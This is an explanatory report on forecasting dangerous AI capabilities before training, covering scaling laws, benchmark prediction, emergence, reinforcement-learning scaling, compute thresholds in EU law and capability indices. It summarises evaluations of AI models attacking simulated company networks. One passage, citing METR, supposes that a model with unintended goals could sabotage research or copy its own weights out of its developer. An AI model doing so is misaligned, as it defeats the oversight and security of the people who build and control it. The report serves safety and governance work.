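# Forecasting Dangerous AI Capabilities Before Training

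## What a forecast made before training has to predict

A developer can estimate some of what a large AI model will be able to do before training it. The forecasts it most needs before committing to training are those of dangerous capabilities. These are abilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as breaking into computer networks, helping someone build a biological weapon, or automating the research that produces even stronger models. Forecasts of these abilities are much less reliable than forecasts of a model's general performance.

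### From plan to release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes several stages in making a model. The developer first collects and cleans data, then starts pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across billions or trillions of examples. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The usual measure of a training run's size is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations it performs, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

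The developer then post-trains the model using chosen examples, human feedback and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Next, engineers connect the model to tools, memory and other software, known as scaffolding. The company's staff usually get access first. The company later releases the model, either as a service over the internet or as a download of the weights, which are the numbers, set in training, that make up the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run it.

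A forecast is possible at any point in this sequence. Before pre-training, the forecaster has only the planned compute and data, some small trial runs, and the record of earlier models. Partway through, the developer can test saved copies of the unfinished model. Once training ends, measurement can replace much of the forecasting. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) explain in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that testers can interact with an existing model but have to infer a future model's capabilities from its predecessors.

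The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that improvements increasingly come from post-training and from extra computing power when the model is used. A forecast made before pre-training therefore also has to cover work that the developer may not have designed yet.

### Five quantities, one break-in

People who ask what the next model "will be able to do", such as whether it could break into a company's network, may mean any of five things.

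The easiest thing to predict is the model's loss, its average error in guessing the next piece of text. The model assigns a probability to every possible next piece, and the loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the correct one. A model that typically gives the correct piece one chance in four has a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39, and lower is better. Scaling laws, which are fitted formulas, predict the loss with good accuracy before training. But the loss is an average over all kinds of text, and very little of that text is about intruding on company networks, so a developer can know the loss to three decimal places and still know very little about the model's ability to break into them.

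A benchmark score, which is a model's result on a fixed set of tasks, comes closer to measuring dangerous capability. Hacking benchmarks often use capture-the-flag challenges, where the model must exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag". The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, gave such challenges to Claude Mythos Preview, which the developer Anthropic announced in April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. However, each challenge tests a skill in isolation, while a real intruder has to chain dozens of steps across many machines.

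So AISI also built a safe copy of the dangerous task, a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps.

A full run of 32 steps needs its own forecast because a small change in the success rate per step can greatly change the chance of finishing. If every step succeeded independently 95% of the time, a full run would succeed 19% of the time; at 99% per step, the figure is 72%. Real steps are not independent, but a few percentage points on single skills can still make a large difference to the chain. Results on one network also do not hold for every network. The same model failed to finish AISI's simulation of an industrial site, where it got stuck in the ordinary IT sections.

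Uplift is a quantity about people: how much better they do with the model than with the tools they had without it. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a ratio,

U = HAI / H,

the performance of people with AI divided by the performance of people without it. A value of 1 means that the model adds nothing. If unaided people cannot do the task at all, H is zero and the ratio is infinite, which they treat as a flag for the highest level of scrutiny.

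*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a hacking experiment in which the research institution RAND split 157 participants into a group with AI tools and a group without. On three complete attack chains, the uplift from AI was mostly statistically insignificant. Novices' completion rate on the easiest chain was 18 percentage points higher with AI, and almost everyone failed the harder chains with or without it.

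Within months, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on models available in April 2026. With simple prompts and minimal supervision, it solved each one in under an hour, at a total cost below $20. This doesn't contradict the trial, because the trial measured people working with 2025 chatbots and the re-test measured newer agents working nearly alone. The re-test also had no human control group, so it didn't measure uplift. But someone who had forecast "uplift from AI in hacking" without specifying which AI and who would use it could have cited either result as confirmation.

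Whether a model provides uplift also depends on the baseline. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes criteria by which one developer judges whether a harmful outcome is "net new" compared with the tools of, for example, 2021, without frontier AI. A model that only matches a free rival provides uplift against that baseline, but none against the tools people have today.

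The last quantity to forecast is expected harm, which is the probability of each harmful event multiplied by the damage it would do, summed over all events. For the break-in, it depends on who wants to attack, whether the developer's safeguards stop them, and how good the defences are. AISI's simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, so AISI declined to say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. Sperisen and colleagues add that AI may be strengthening defenders as well. A forecaster therefore needs a threat model, which is a stated route from the capability to the harm. Expected harm could fall while models get better at the task if companies patch their systems fast enough.

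### Why the forecast has to come first

*AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests models for dangerous capabilities, explains why testing a powerful AI model just before release is too late to prevent some harms. Such testing is good enough for most products because the main danger is to the buyer, but an AI model can cause harm before it is released. Once the weights exist, someone can steal them. Employees can misuse the model before any outsider knows about it. A model that pursues goals nobody intended might sabotage research or copy its own weights out of the company while staff are still training it or using it internally.

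METR also points out that training is harder to undo than use. Withdrawing a model from the public ends the risk from public use, but the weights can still be stolen. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) suggests that developers consider deleting the weights in the worst cases, though that will not be easy for a company that has just spent hundreds of millions of dollars on them.

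The case for forecasting is strongest where the danger comes from theft or from the model's own actions. For misuse by customers, Barnett and Thiergart accept that sufficiently thorough tests on the finished model could work, since the developer can still add safeguards or withhold the model, provided nobody steals it first. For a model that acts against its developer, they think tests after training may come too late.

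Strong security against theft takes months to build, and so do safeguards against misuse. Vaccaro and colleagues note that a large uplift study can also take months to plan, run and analyse. RAND's trial ended in January 2026 but appeared in late May, when the April agents had already made its results out of date. A developer that waits for test results before it starts preparing will have a dangerous model without adequate protection until the preparations are finished.

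A forecast made before training can help a developer decide whether to train the model, whether to delay, how much security to put in place first, and who should get access. METR wants developers to forecast capabilities and avoid building models that their protections cannot handle. Anderljung and colleagues propose starting training only once safety and security milestones are met, or testing more often during the run. The decision about access can wait until the model is finished, but a forecast gives the developer time to prepare restrictions.

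On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that more than 100 technical employees were to move from frontier development to projects including alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted a higher standard for its next generation of models. This decision implies a forecast, because security that was good enough for the last model is inadequate for the next one only if somebody expects the next one to be more dangerous or more worth stealing.

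Amodei wants governments to be able to force such decisions. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that his proposals include blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. To block training on those grounds, a regulator would need an estimate of what the model will be able to do.

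### How researchers came to see the problem

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) is the best-known early statement of the contrast between predictable loss and unpredictable abilities. It reported that loss fell smoothly as developers added compute, data and model size, while particular skills could appear abruptly. Its clearest example was three-digit addition in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters (weights) got under 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion version got 8%, and the 175-billion version got 80%.

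Ganguli and colleagues compared predicting a model's specific abilities to predicting the weather on a single day, which is harder than predicting a seasonal average. They also argued that smooth scaling made large models a safer investment, so companies would keep building them without knowing which specific abilities the models would have. Addition is harmless, but they warned that harmful abilities might appear in the same way.

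A year later Anderljung and colleagues framed the observation as a problem for regulators. Their "Unexpected Capabilities Problem" is that dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably and go undetected, during development and after release. They noted that researchers disagreed about how sudden the jumps were. They also conceded that no rigorous method existed for telling in advance whether a planned model would be dangerous. As a crude substitute, they suggested treating any broadly capable model trained with more than some amount of compute, for example 10²⁶ FLOP, as potentially dangerous. They cited a survey of 51 experts in which 94% agreed that leading developers should assess risks before training.

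Those statements describe the models and methods of their time. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still distinguishes predictable overall loss from individual capabilities that don't follow the extrapolated trend, but it also covers newer work in which researchers forecast specific behaviours directly instead of inferring them from the loss.

### What makes a forecast checkable

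"The next model may pose serious cyber risks" cannot turn out to be wrong. A checkable forecast needs a quantity, a model or a date, a probability, and a rule for deciding whether it came true. An invented example: *if we train our next model with 10²⁷ FLOP, there is a 70% chance that it will complete The Last Ones in at least 5 of 10 attempts, with a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt, when AISI tests it within two months of the end of post-training.* (A token is a word or part of a word.)

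Whether a forecast comes true can depend on the token budget. AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps on this network with 10 million tokens and 16 with 100 million. A forecast of "at least 12 steps" would be true only at the larger budget.

Prompts, tools and scaffolding matter just as much. Together with the running budget, they make up elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out what a model can do. Barnett and Thiergart describe a test in which GPT-4 Turbo, an earlier OpenAI model, exploited 5% of a set of software flaws. With better scaffolding, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. If the rule doesn't specify the elicitation, the forecaster and a critic can both claim to have been right.

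A forecast that names a model depends on a training plan, while one that names a date ("by the end of 2027, some model will…") depends on every developer's progress, including competitors whose plans the forecaster cannot see. The "if" in the example also matters, because an alarming forecast may persuade the developer to cancel the run, and then nobody will find out whether it was correct. Forecasts of harm have a similar problem, since a good warning may lead to safeguards that prevent the harm and make the forecast look wrong. The forecaster should therefore state which safeguards the number assumes.

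A forecast can be scored because it includes a probability. A common method, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while a 50% forecast always scores 0.25. A single good score may be luck, so judging a forecaster's knowledge requires an average over many forecasts.

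Forecasts of some of the five quantities can be scored far more often than forecasts of others. The loss is known as soon as the run ends, and benchmark results can follow within days. Measuring uplift requires a trial with human participants. Expected harm is the hardest to check because rare events account for most of it. If one forecaster puts the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack at 1% and another puts it at 0.1%, both will most likely see a year without one.

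## Predicting loss and benchmark scores from training compute

Very large training runs cost too much to repeat, so developers first train a series of much smaller models by the same method and extrapolate from the results. This usually takes two steps. A scaling law predicts loss from training compute, and a second curve predicts the benchmark score from that loss. The first step works well, but the second works for only some benchmarks, and it's often hard to tell in advance which ones.

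### From small runs to the final loss

A developer can estimate the compute of a planned run from the size of the model and the amount of data. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (Gadre, Smyrnis et al., 2024) uses the standard approximation C ≈ 6ND, where C is compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta extrapolated from small runs to its budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and arrived at a model with 402 billion parameters, trained on 16.55 trillion tokens. The approximation gives about 4.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP for that model, which is close to the budget.

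The scaling law itself has three constants:

L(C) = E + A·C^(−a)

E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited compute because part of any text is unpredictable. The other term is the loss that more training can remove. The forecaster fits E, A and a to the small runs, then enters the large run's compute to predict its loss. If a is 0.05, every tenfold increase in compute removes about 11% of the loss above E.

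The constants apply to only one training recipe. Many developers train a small model on far more data than is optimal for the compute, because a small model is cheaper to run. Gadre and colleagues found that this practice shifts A but leaves the exponent about the same, so a forecaster can correct for it. They predicted the loss of two models from experiments totalling 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 1/300 of the compute used to train each model.

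OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) extrapolates further. OpenAI fitted the same kind of curve to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and used it to predict GPT-4's final loss on an internal codebase that was not in the training data. The prediction was very accurate. OpenAI made it shortly after the run started but used no partial results, so it could have made the same prediction before training.

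### From loss to a score

Weak models score zero or at chance on a benchmark, and very strong models get nearly everything right. Between these extremes, the score rises as the loss falls, so forecasters usually fit an S-shaped curve relating the two.

In this invented example, the small runs give L(C) = 1.8 + 8.36·C^(−0.05), and accuracy on one benchmark is 1/(1 + exp(20(L − 2.27))).

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss | Accuracy |
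|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 2.545 | 0.4% |
| 10²² | 2.464 | 2% |
| 10²³ | 2.392 | 8% |
| 10²⁴ | 2.327 | 24% |
| 10²⁵ | 2.270 | 50% |
| 10²⁶ | 2.219 | 74% |

Suppose the developer can afford trial runs of up to 10²² FLOP and plans a final run of 10²⁵. The forecast is a loss of 2.27 and a score of 50%. If the loss turns out to be 2.25, the score will be about 60%, and if it turns out to be 2.29, about 40%. An error of less than 1% in the loss therefore moves the score by ten points. With the result at 10²² held fixed, a small change in the exponent, from 0.050 to 0.056 or 0.044, would be enough to produce such an error.

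That calculation also makes forecasting look easier than it is, because it assumes that the accuracy curve is known. In practice, the trial models scored between 0.4% and 2%, and many S-shaped curves fit those scores but diverge beyond them.

Meta got round this difficulty by using older models. Its trial runs used between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP. Meta measured each trial model's loss on the correct answers to ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. It then extrapolated the trend to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the compute used to train the largest Llama 3 model and 3,800 times that of the largest trial run. To fit the curve from loss to accuracy, it added the Llama 2 models, which had been trained with more compute than the trial runs. The final forecast only slightly underestimated the largest Llama 3 model's accuracy. This is an impressive result on one benchmark,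 but a developer without a previous generation of models would have had to guess the upper part of the curve.

OpenAI skipped the loss and predicted a coding score directly from compute. HumanEval is a set of short programming problems, and a model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI fitted

−(average of log pass rate) = α·C^(−k)

to models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them, and registered its predictions before training ended. The report shows the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. The predictions for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one.

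OpenAI's prediction succeeded because it used the logarithm of the pass rate. A rise from 0.1% to 1% is barely visible on an ordinary scale but is a large, measurable change on a logarithmic one. However, the logarithm of zero is undefined, so OpenAI could only use problems that every model in the fit could solve at least once, given enough attempts. This limits the method, because small models never complete many of the dangerous tasks that a forecaster cares about.

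The same report includes a task on which extrapolation would have gone in the wrong direction. In Hindsight Neglect, the model must judge whether a bet was worth taking by its odds, not by whether it won. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the examples in the prompt are correctly labeled but misleading, and that the question then describes a bet whose outcome doesn't match its expected value. Models start at around the level of random guessing and fall below it at about 10²² FLOP, but GPT-4 reversed the decline. OpenAI used the task to illustrate that some capabilities remain hard to predict, and said it planned to register forecasts for a range of capabilities before future large training runs.

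### Why a good loss forecast can give a bad score forecast

One cause is how multiple-choice tests work. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf et al., 2024) traced the calculation from loss to accuracy step by step, using five model families and a dozen well-known benchmarks.

As compute grows, the probability that a model gives to the correct answer rises fairly smoothly. But on a multiple-choice question, testers count whichever of the listed options has the highest probability as the model's answer. In a hypothetical example, a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 2% and the most likely wrong one 1%, while a larger model gives them 4% and 5%. Only the small model gets the question right, although the larger model gives the correct answer twice the probability.

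Schaeffer and colleagues measured how closely models' results on each benchmark question correlated with training compute. On ARC Challenge, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the result was the log probability of the correct answer. When they divided that answer's probability by the total probability of all the available answers, the share fell to 40%, and scoring each answer as right or wrong reduced it further. To predict benchmark scores, a forecaster must therefore also predict how the model spreads probability among the wrong answers, which the scaling law for loss doesn't cover. They think separate scaling laws for the wrong answers may be possible.

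*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examined how often the second step works. It reanalyzed 46 tasks on which Gadre and colleagues had tested their models and found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 (39%). On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or showed too much noise or too little trend to extrapolate.

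The 39% figure calls for caution because Lourie and colleagues counted a task as predictable only if a simple transformation of the loss turned the trend into a straight line. A clean S-curve with a sharp rise therefore counted as a failure. The models also had at most 6.9 billion parameters, and models that small score close to chance on many tasks. But forecasters who work from small trial runs face the same limitation.

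The trend can depend on details of the test, which is more worrying for forecasters. Lourie and colleagues compared two projects that had trained models on some of the same data and tested them on ten of the same tasks. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice benchmark of everyday knowledge, one project's scores rose and fell irregularly while the other's followed a clean scaling law. The projects differed in the number of answer choices, among other things. Changing the text used to measure the loss could also reverse which of two training datasets appeared to give better scores for the same loss.

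*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that loss corresponds to capability, even when model size and architecture change, as long as the pre-training data stays the same. But developers change their data from one model generation to the next, often to improve particular abilities.

#### Averages and direct predictions

Averages over many tasks are easier to predict than single tasks. Gadre and colleagues predicted the average error over 17 tasks to within one percentage point, for a model trained with 20 times as much compute as the experiments behind the forecast, but they found individual tasks harder to predict. This is partly because errors cancel when averaged. If forecasts for 17 tasks each miss by about eight points in unrelated directions, the forecast for the average misses by about two. They also had to limit the average to tasks on which a model with only 154 million parameters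 could already beat guessing by ten points. An average like this helps a developer decide whether a training run is worth the money, but it is little help in predicting a particular ability that small models lack.

The two-step method may itself be part of the problem. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, a paper from Apple, predict accuracy Q directly from compute with a formula much like OpenAI's:

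−log Q = A / C^α

For multiple-choice tests, Krajewski and colleagues rescaled accuracy so that random guessing scores zero. They fitted the formula to models trained with up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and tested it on models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Across twelve benchmarks, the direct forecasts missed by 1.5 points on average, against 4.4 and 4.7 points for two versions of the two-step method. The researchers attribute the two-step method's larger errors to the second curve magnifying any error in the predicted loss, as in the invented example above.

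This is the best evidence that benchmark scores are more predictable than commonly believed. It doesn't refute the finding of Lourie and colleagues, because Krajewski and colleagues left out results less than five points above guessing and found that the method becomes reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differs by task. They also extrapolated by a factor of only 6.7 in compute, compared with the 3,800 that Meta covered on ARC Challenge. When Krajewski and colleagues trained models on general web text alone, general question-answering still improved predictably but scores on code and mathematics fell to chance, so compute predicted those scores only for a given mixture of data.

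### Are sudden gains real?

GPT-3's leap in three-digit addition is an example of what researchers call emergence, where an ability is absent in small models and then appears quickly at a larger scale. Since 2023, researchers have disputed whether emergence comes from the models themselves or from how their abilities are measured.

Those who attribute apparent jumps in capability to the measurements point out that many tests give no credit for a nearly correct answer. If a task requires ten correct tokens in a row, a model that gets each token right 50% of the time completes it about once in a thousand attempts, while a model that gets each right 90% of the time completes it in 35% of attempts. The score may therefore stay near zero and then rise sharply even though the underlying skill improves steadily. Small samples make this worse, because a hundred attempts will usually show no successes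 from a model that succeeds once in a thousand. Schaeffer and colleagues cite several studies, including their own earlier work, in which apparent jumps came from the metric or from too few samples.

Changing the metric doesn't always make the jump go away. Lourie and colleagues point to cases that remain "stubbornly emergent", and *Small-Scale Experiments* similarly concludes that good metrics reduce the irregularity without eliminating it. In other research, an ability starts to improve only once the loss falls below a particular level, which would be a real change in the model's behaviour. Even Schaeffer and colleagues, who had done much to promote the measurement explanation, found in 2024 that a smoother metric, the Brier score, didn't restore the lost connection with compute.

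Some jumps are products of the metric and some probably aren't. Whatever the cause, forecasters can extrapolate a trend if small models show a measurable signal before the jump, as with OpenAI's log pass rates, but they have no data if small models show nothing. Fine-tuning small models on a task can sometimes bring out such a signal earlier.

A jump produced by the metric can also have real consequences. An intruder who completes 31 of the 32 steps needed to take over a network hasn't taken it over. The network's owners care about full takeovers, which can rise abruptly even when the model's reliability at each step improves smoothly.

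### Reinforcement learning

All of the forecasts so far concern pre-training, and Krajewski and colleagues say that later training can change the scores. Much of what models can now do in mathematics, programming and long tasks with tools comes from reinforcement learning, which uses compute very differently. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU hours for reinforcement learning on R1-Zero, its early reasoning model, which was only 3.75% of the model's pre-training compute. It also reports that OpenAI increased its reinforcement-learning compute more than tenfold between its o1 and o3 models. A scaling law that adds the two kinds of compute together would predict almost no change in scores in either case.

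Khatri and colleagues propose a separate law for reinforcement learning, with the model and training data held fixed:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the model's success rate on test problems, R₀ is its starting value, and A is the ceiling it approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the total gain, and B sets how steeply the success rate rises. After more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments, the researchers settled on a training recipe and tested the law. They fitted it to the first 50,000 hours of a run on a model with 8 billion parameters and predicted the rest, up to 100,000 hours. The results closely followed the predicted curve. On a larger model, they fitted the first 16,000 hours and predicted up to 45,000.

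Those are extrapolations by factors of two and just under three, whereas OpenAI's loss forecast covered a factor of 10,000. They also apply to new problems from the same mathematics collection that the model trained on. The ceiling depends on technical choices that look minor. When Khatri and colleagues used more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer, the estimated ceiling rose from 52% to 61%. They also found that some methods that look better in short runs do worse in long ones. A developer that improves its recipe between the trial and the final run must refit the law.

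*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) tests the S-shaped law on tasks unlike the training problems and compares it with a simpler law, in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. Both laws fitted the first 200 training steps almost equally well. Training then continued to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. A model trained only on mathematics kept improving roughly as the simpler law predicted, while one trained on mathematics and code levelled off, as the S-shaped law predicted. Predictions for mathematics were reliable up to about twice the compute, but those for coding and planning were much less reliable.

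This makes a dangerous ability hard to forecast. The early part of a run doesn't show whether the model is about to level off, and the two laws' predictions differ greatly further out. An ability such as hacking is also likely to differ from at least some of the problems in training, and the predictions were weakest when there was such a difference.

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a developer could forecast the effect of reinforcement learning before pre-training has finished. They used chess, where it was practical to vary everything. They trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. The pre-training loss predicted how well a model would do after a given amount of reinforcement learning, and models that had seen more games improved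 faster. A 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern. This gives developers a way to forecast the finished model's performance from their pre-training plans, although so far only for small models in narrow subjects.

The chess results are also a reason to distrust tests run on a model before reinforcement learning. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes led the model to correct moves that it had almost never chosen before. A tester who tried the earlier model a few times would have missed them.

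Longer-range predictions exist outside language models. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports accurate forecasts over a hundredfold increase in compute for agents trained to play two video games, Starpilot and Craftax. Elo scores, which rate players against one another, were much more predictable than the agents' average game scores. These results suggest that reinforcement learning isn't inherently unpredictable and that the choice of measure matters here too. But a game agent trained on a single environment is much simpler than a language model already trained on a large part of the internet.

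### Computation at running time and better algorithms

A finished model can also do better if its user spends more on running it. The user can let it reason for longer, or have it try the same problem many times. Krajewski and colleagues extended their formula to the second case. They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and fitted

log(−log Q) = log A + α·log C + β·log k + δ·log C·log k

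to results on HumanEval. Having fitted it to smaller models and up to 32 attempts, they predicted the results for larger models and more attempts with an average error of 2.8 points. The last term captures an interaction between training and running: extra attempts help a well-trained model more than a poorly trained one.

Pass@k is a fair measure only where someone can identify the successful attempt. Programmers can do this by running tests, and attackers can often do it by checking whether an exploit got them in. An attacker with a large budget may therefore get far more out of a model than its single-attempt score suggests. However, the formula comes from models trained without reinforcement learning and may not hold for models trained with it. In the chess experiments, reinforcement learning kept raising the success rate on a single attempt, but for the larger models it barely changed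 the success rate over 16 attempts.

No equally simple law holds for longer tasks. AISI's results for Claude Opus 4.6 at two token budgets give only two points on a curve, for one model on one network, so a forecaster has little reason to trust an extrapolation from them.

Better algorithms cause a different problem, because they increase the capability gained from each FLOP. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating advanced AI, reports that training compute has grown more than fourfold a year since 2017 and describes algorithmic progress as similarly fast. If a new method makes training four times as efficient, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP achieves what used to take 4 × 10²⁵. In the invented example above, this would raise the score from 50% to 65% with no change in compute.

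A developer can account for algorithmic improvements it already has by rerunning its small experiments with the new method, but it can't do this for improvements its researchers make partway through the project. Outsiders are worse off because they rarely know the method at all. *Retrospective on 'GPT-4 Predictions' After the Release of GPT-4*, an outside forecaster's review of an attempt to predict GPT-4 from scaling laws, names the neglect of algorithmic advances as the approach's biggest limitation. Partly for this reason, many forecasters now use capability indices and time horizons to extrapolate from the results of finished models, which already reflect algorithmic improvements.

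### What this means for legal thresholds

Training compute still appeals to lawmakers because a developer can calculate it before training and a regulator can check the calculation. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider of a model with systemic risk must notify the Commission while developing it and take steps to keep it safe and secure. The EU amended the Act in 2026. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the Act will take full effect in 2028.

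Nothing in the scaling laws makes 10²⁵ special. Loss falls smoothly on both sides of the line, and when an ability does jump, it does so at a different point for each task. The threshold roughly separates large models from small ones. The law partly allows for this by treating the threshold as a presumption of systemic risk. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that, under the Commission's guidelines, a provider above the line can argue from the model's capabilities that it doesn't pose a systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model as posing a systemic risk on other grounds.

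The 10²⁵ threshold will also become a worse proxy for what it is supposed to represent. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations* quotes the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models. That standard rises as the most advanced models improve, but the threshold is fixed. Llama 3 crossed it in 2024 and is now far behind the most advanced models. Better algorithms will also let models trained with less than 10²⁵ operations do things that once required more. If a given level of ability is dangerous regardless of what the best models can do, the threshold will miss models that reach that level with less compute.

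Compute thresholds can also miss capabilities gained in post-training. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the count includes pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning therefore counts, but only in proportion to its FLOP. If a developer pre-trained a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and then used the same share of compute for reinforcement learning as DeepSeek did for R1-Zero, the total would reach only about 9.3 × 10²⁴. The model might improve greatly at mathematics and programming and still fall below the threshold. Compute used to run the finished model doesn't count as training compute.

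The rule for companies that modify somebody else's model has the same gap. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that a company takes on a provider's duties if its changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines' indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used about a ninth of that threshold.

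*Certified Safe* proposes keeping a compute threshold and requiring developers above it to apply to a regulator for permission before training. Their applications would include estimates of how the model's capabilities will progress. One of the main difficulties the proposal lists is that the threshold may not filter out safe models. Developers below the threshold would not have to make a forecast, so it would have to be low enough to catch a dangerous model that needed unusually little compute.

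## Predicting the next model from the results of earlier ones

Outsiders can rarely use scaling laws, because most leading developers no longer publish how much compute they train with. They do publish test results and release dates, so outside forecasters extrapolate from those. Some combine many benchmarks into one measure of general ability. Others track the length of the tasks that models can complete, or ask many people for predictions and take the median. These forecasts usually concern the best model in the world at some date, not the model from a particular training run. A developer can still use them if it expects its next model to be close to the best at release.

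### One number for general ability

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto built a forecasting method on this regularity in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). They put published scores in a table, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and applied principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the weighted sum of the columns that captures as much of the difference between models as possible. This sum, called PC-1, accounts for about 80% of the variation in scores, according to Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, who extended the method in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025).

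To forecast a benchmark score, the forecaster fits an S-shaped curve relating PC-1 to the score, estimates the next model's PC-1, and reads the score off the curve. Within one family of models, PC-1 rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, so a developer can estimate the next model's PC-1 from its planned compute. The method uses released models, which saves the compute needed to train small ones specially. But Pimpale and colleagues warn that a line fitted to one family would underestimate future scores because it leaves out the better algorithms of later families.

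PC-1 also stops being useful once strong models get nearly everything right on the benchmarks that make it up. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) deals with this by linking old benchmarks to new ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, calculates it from 41 benchmarks. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different exams. It estimates an ability for each model, and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark, so that

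expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Models need not all take the same tests. If two models have no benchmark in common but a third has taken tests with each of them, the third model connects them. Only differences between C and D affect the result, so the units are arbitrary. Epoch fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

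An index value means little on its own, so Epoch AI also publishes curves that convert index values into expected benchmark scores. Suppose a hypothetical benchmark has a difficulty of 160 and a slope of 0.15. If the best model is at 154 on the index, it should score 29%. If the index then rises by 15.5 points in a year, its pace as of January 2026, the best model a year later should score 81%. The estimate is most sensitive near the middle of the curve, where an error of three index points changes the expected score by about 11 percentage points.

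Old benchmarks are poor evidence about strong models for the same reason. *A benchmark is a sensor* works through a toy version of the index, in which a model that scores in a benchmark's useful range gets an estimate of 161.6, plus or minus 0.75. A score of 95% would give an estimate of 176, plus or minus 4, because near the top of the curve a large difference in ability produces only a small difference in score. Epoch has since moved the index to a Bayesian model, which gives better-justified estimates of its uncertainty, according to Barry (2026) in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*.

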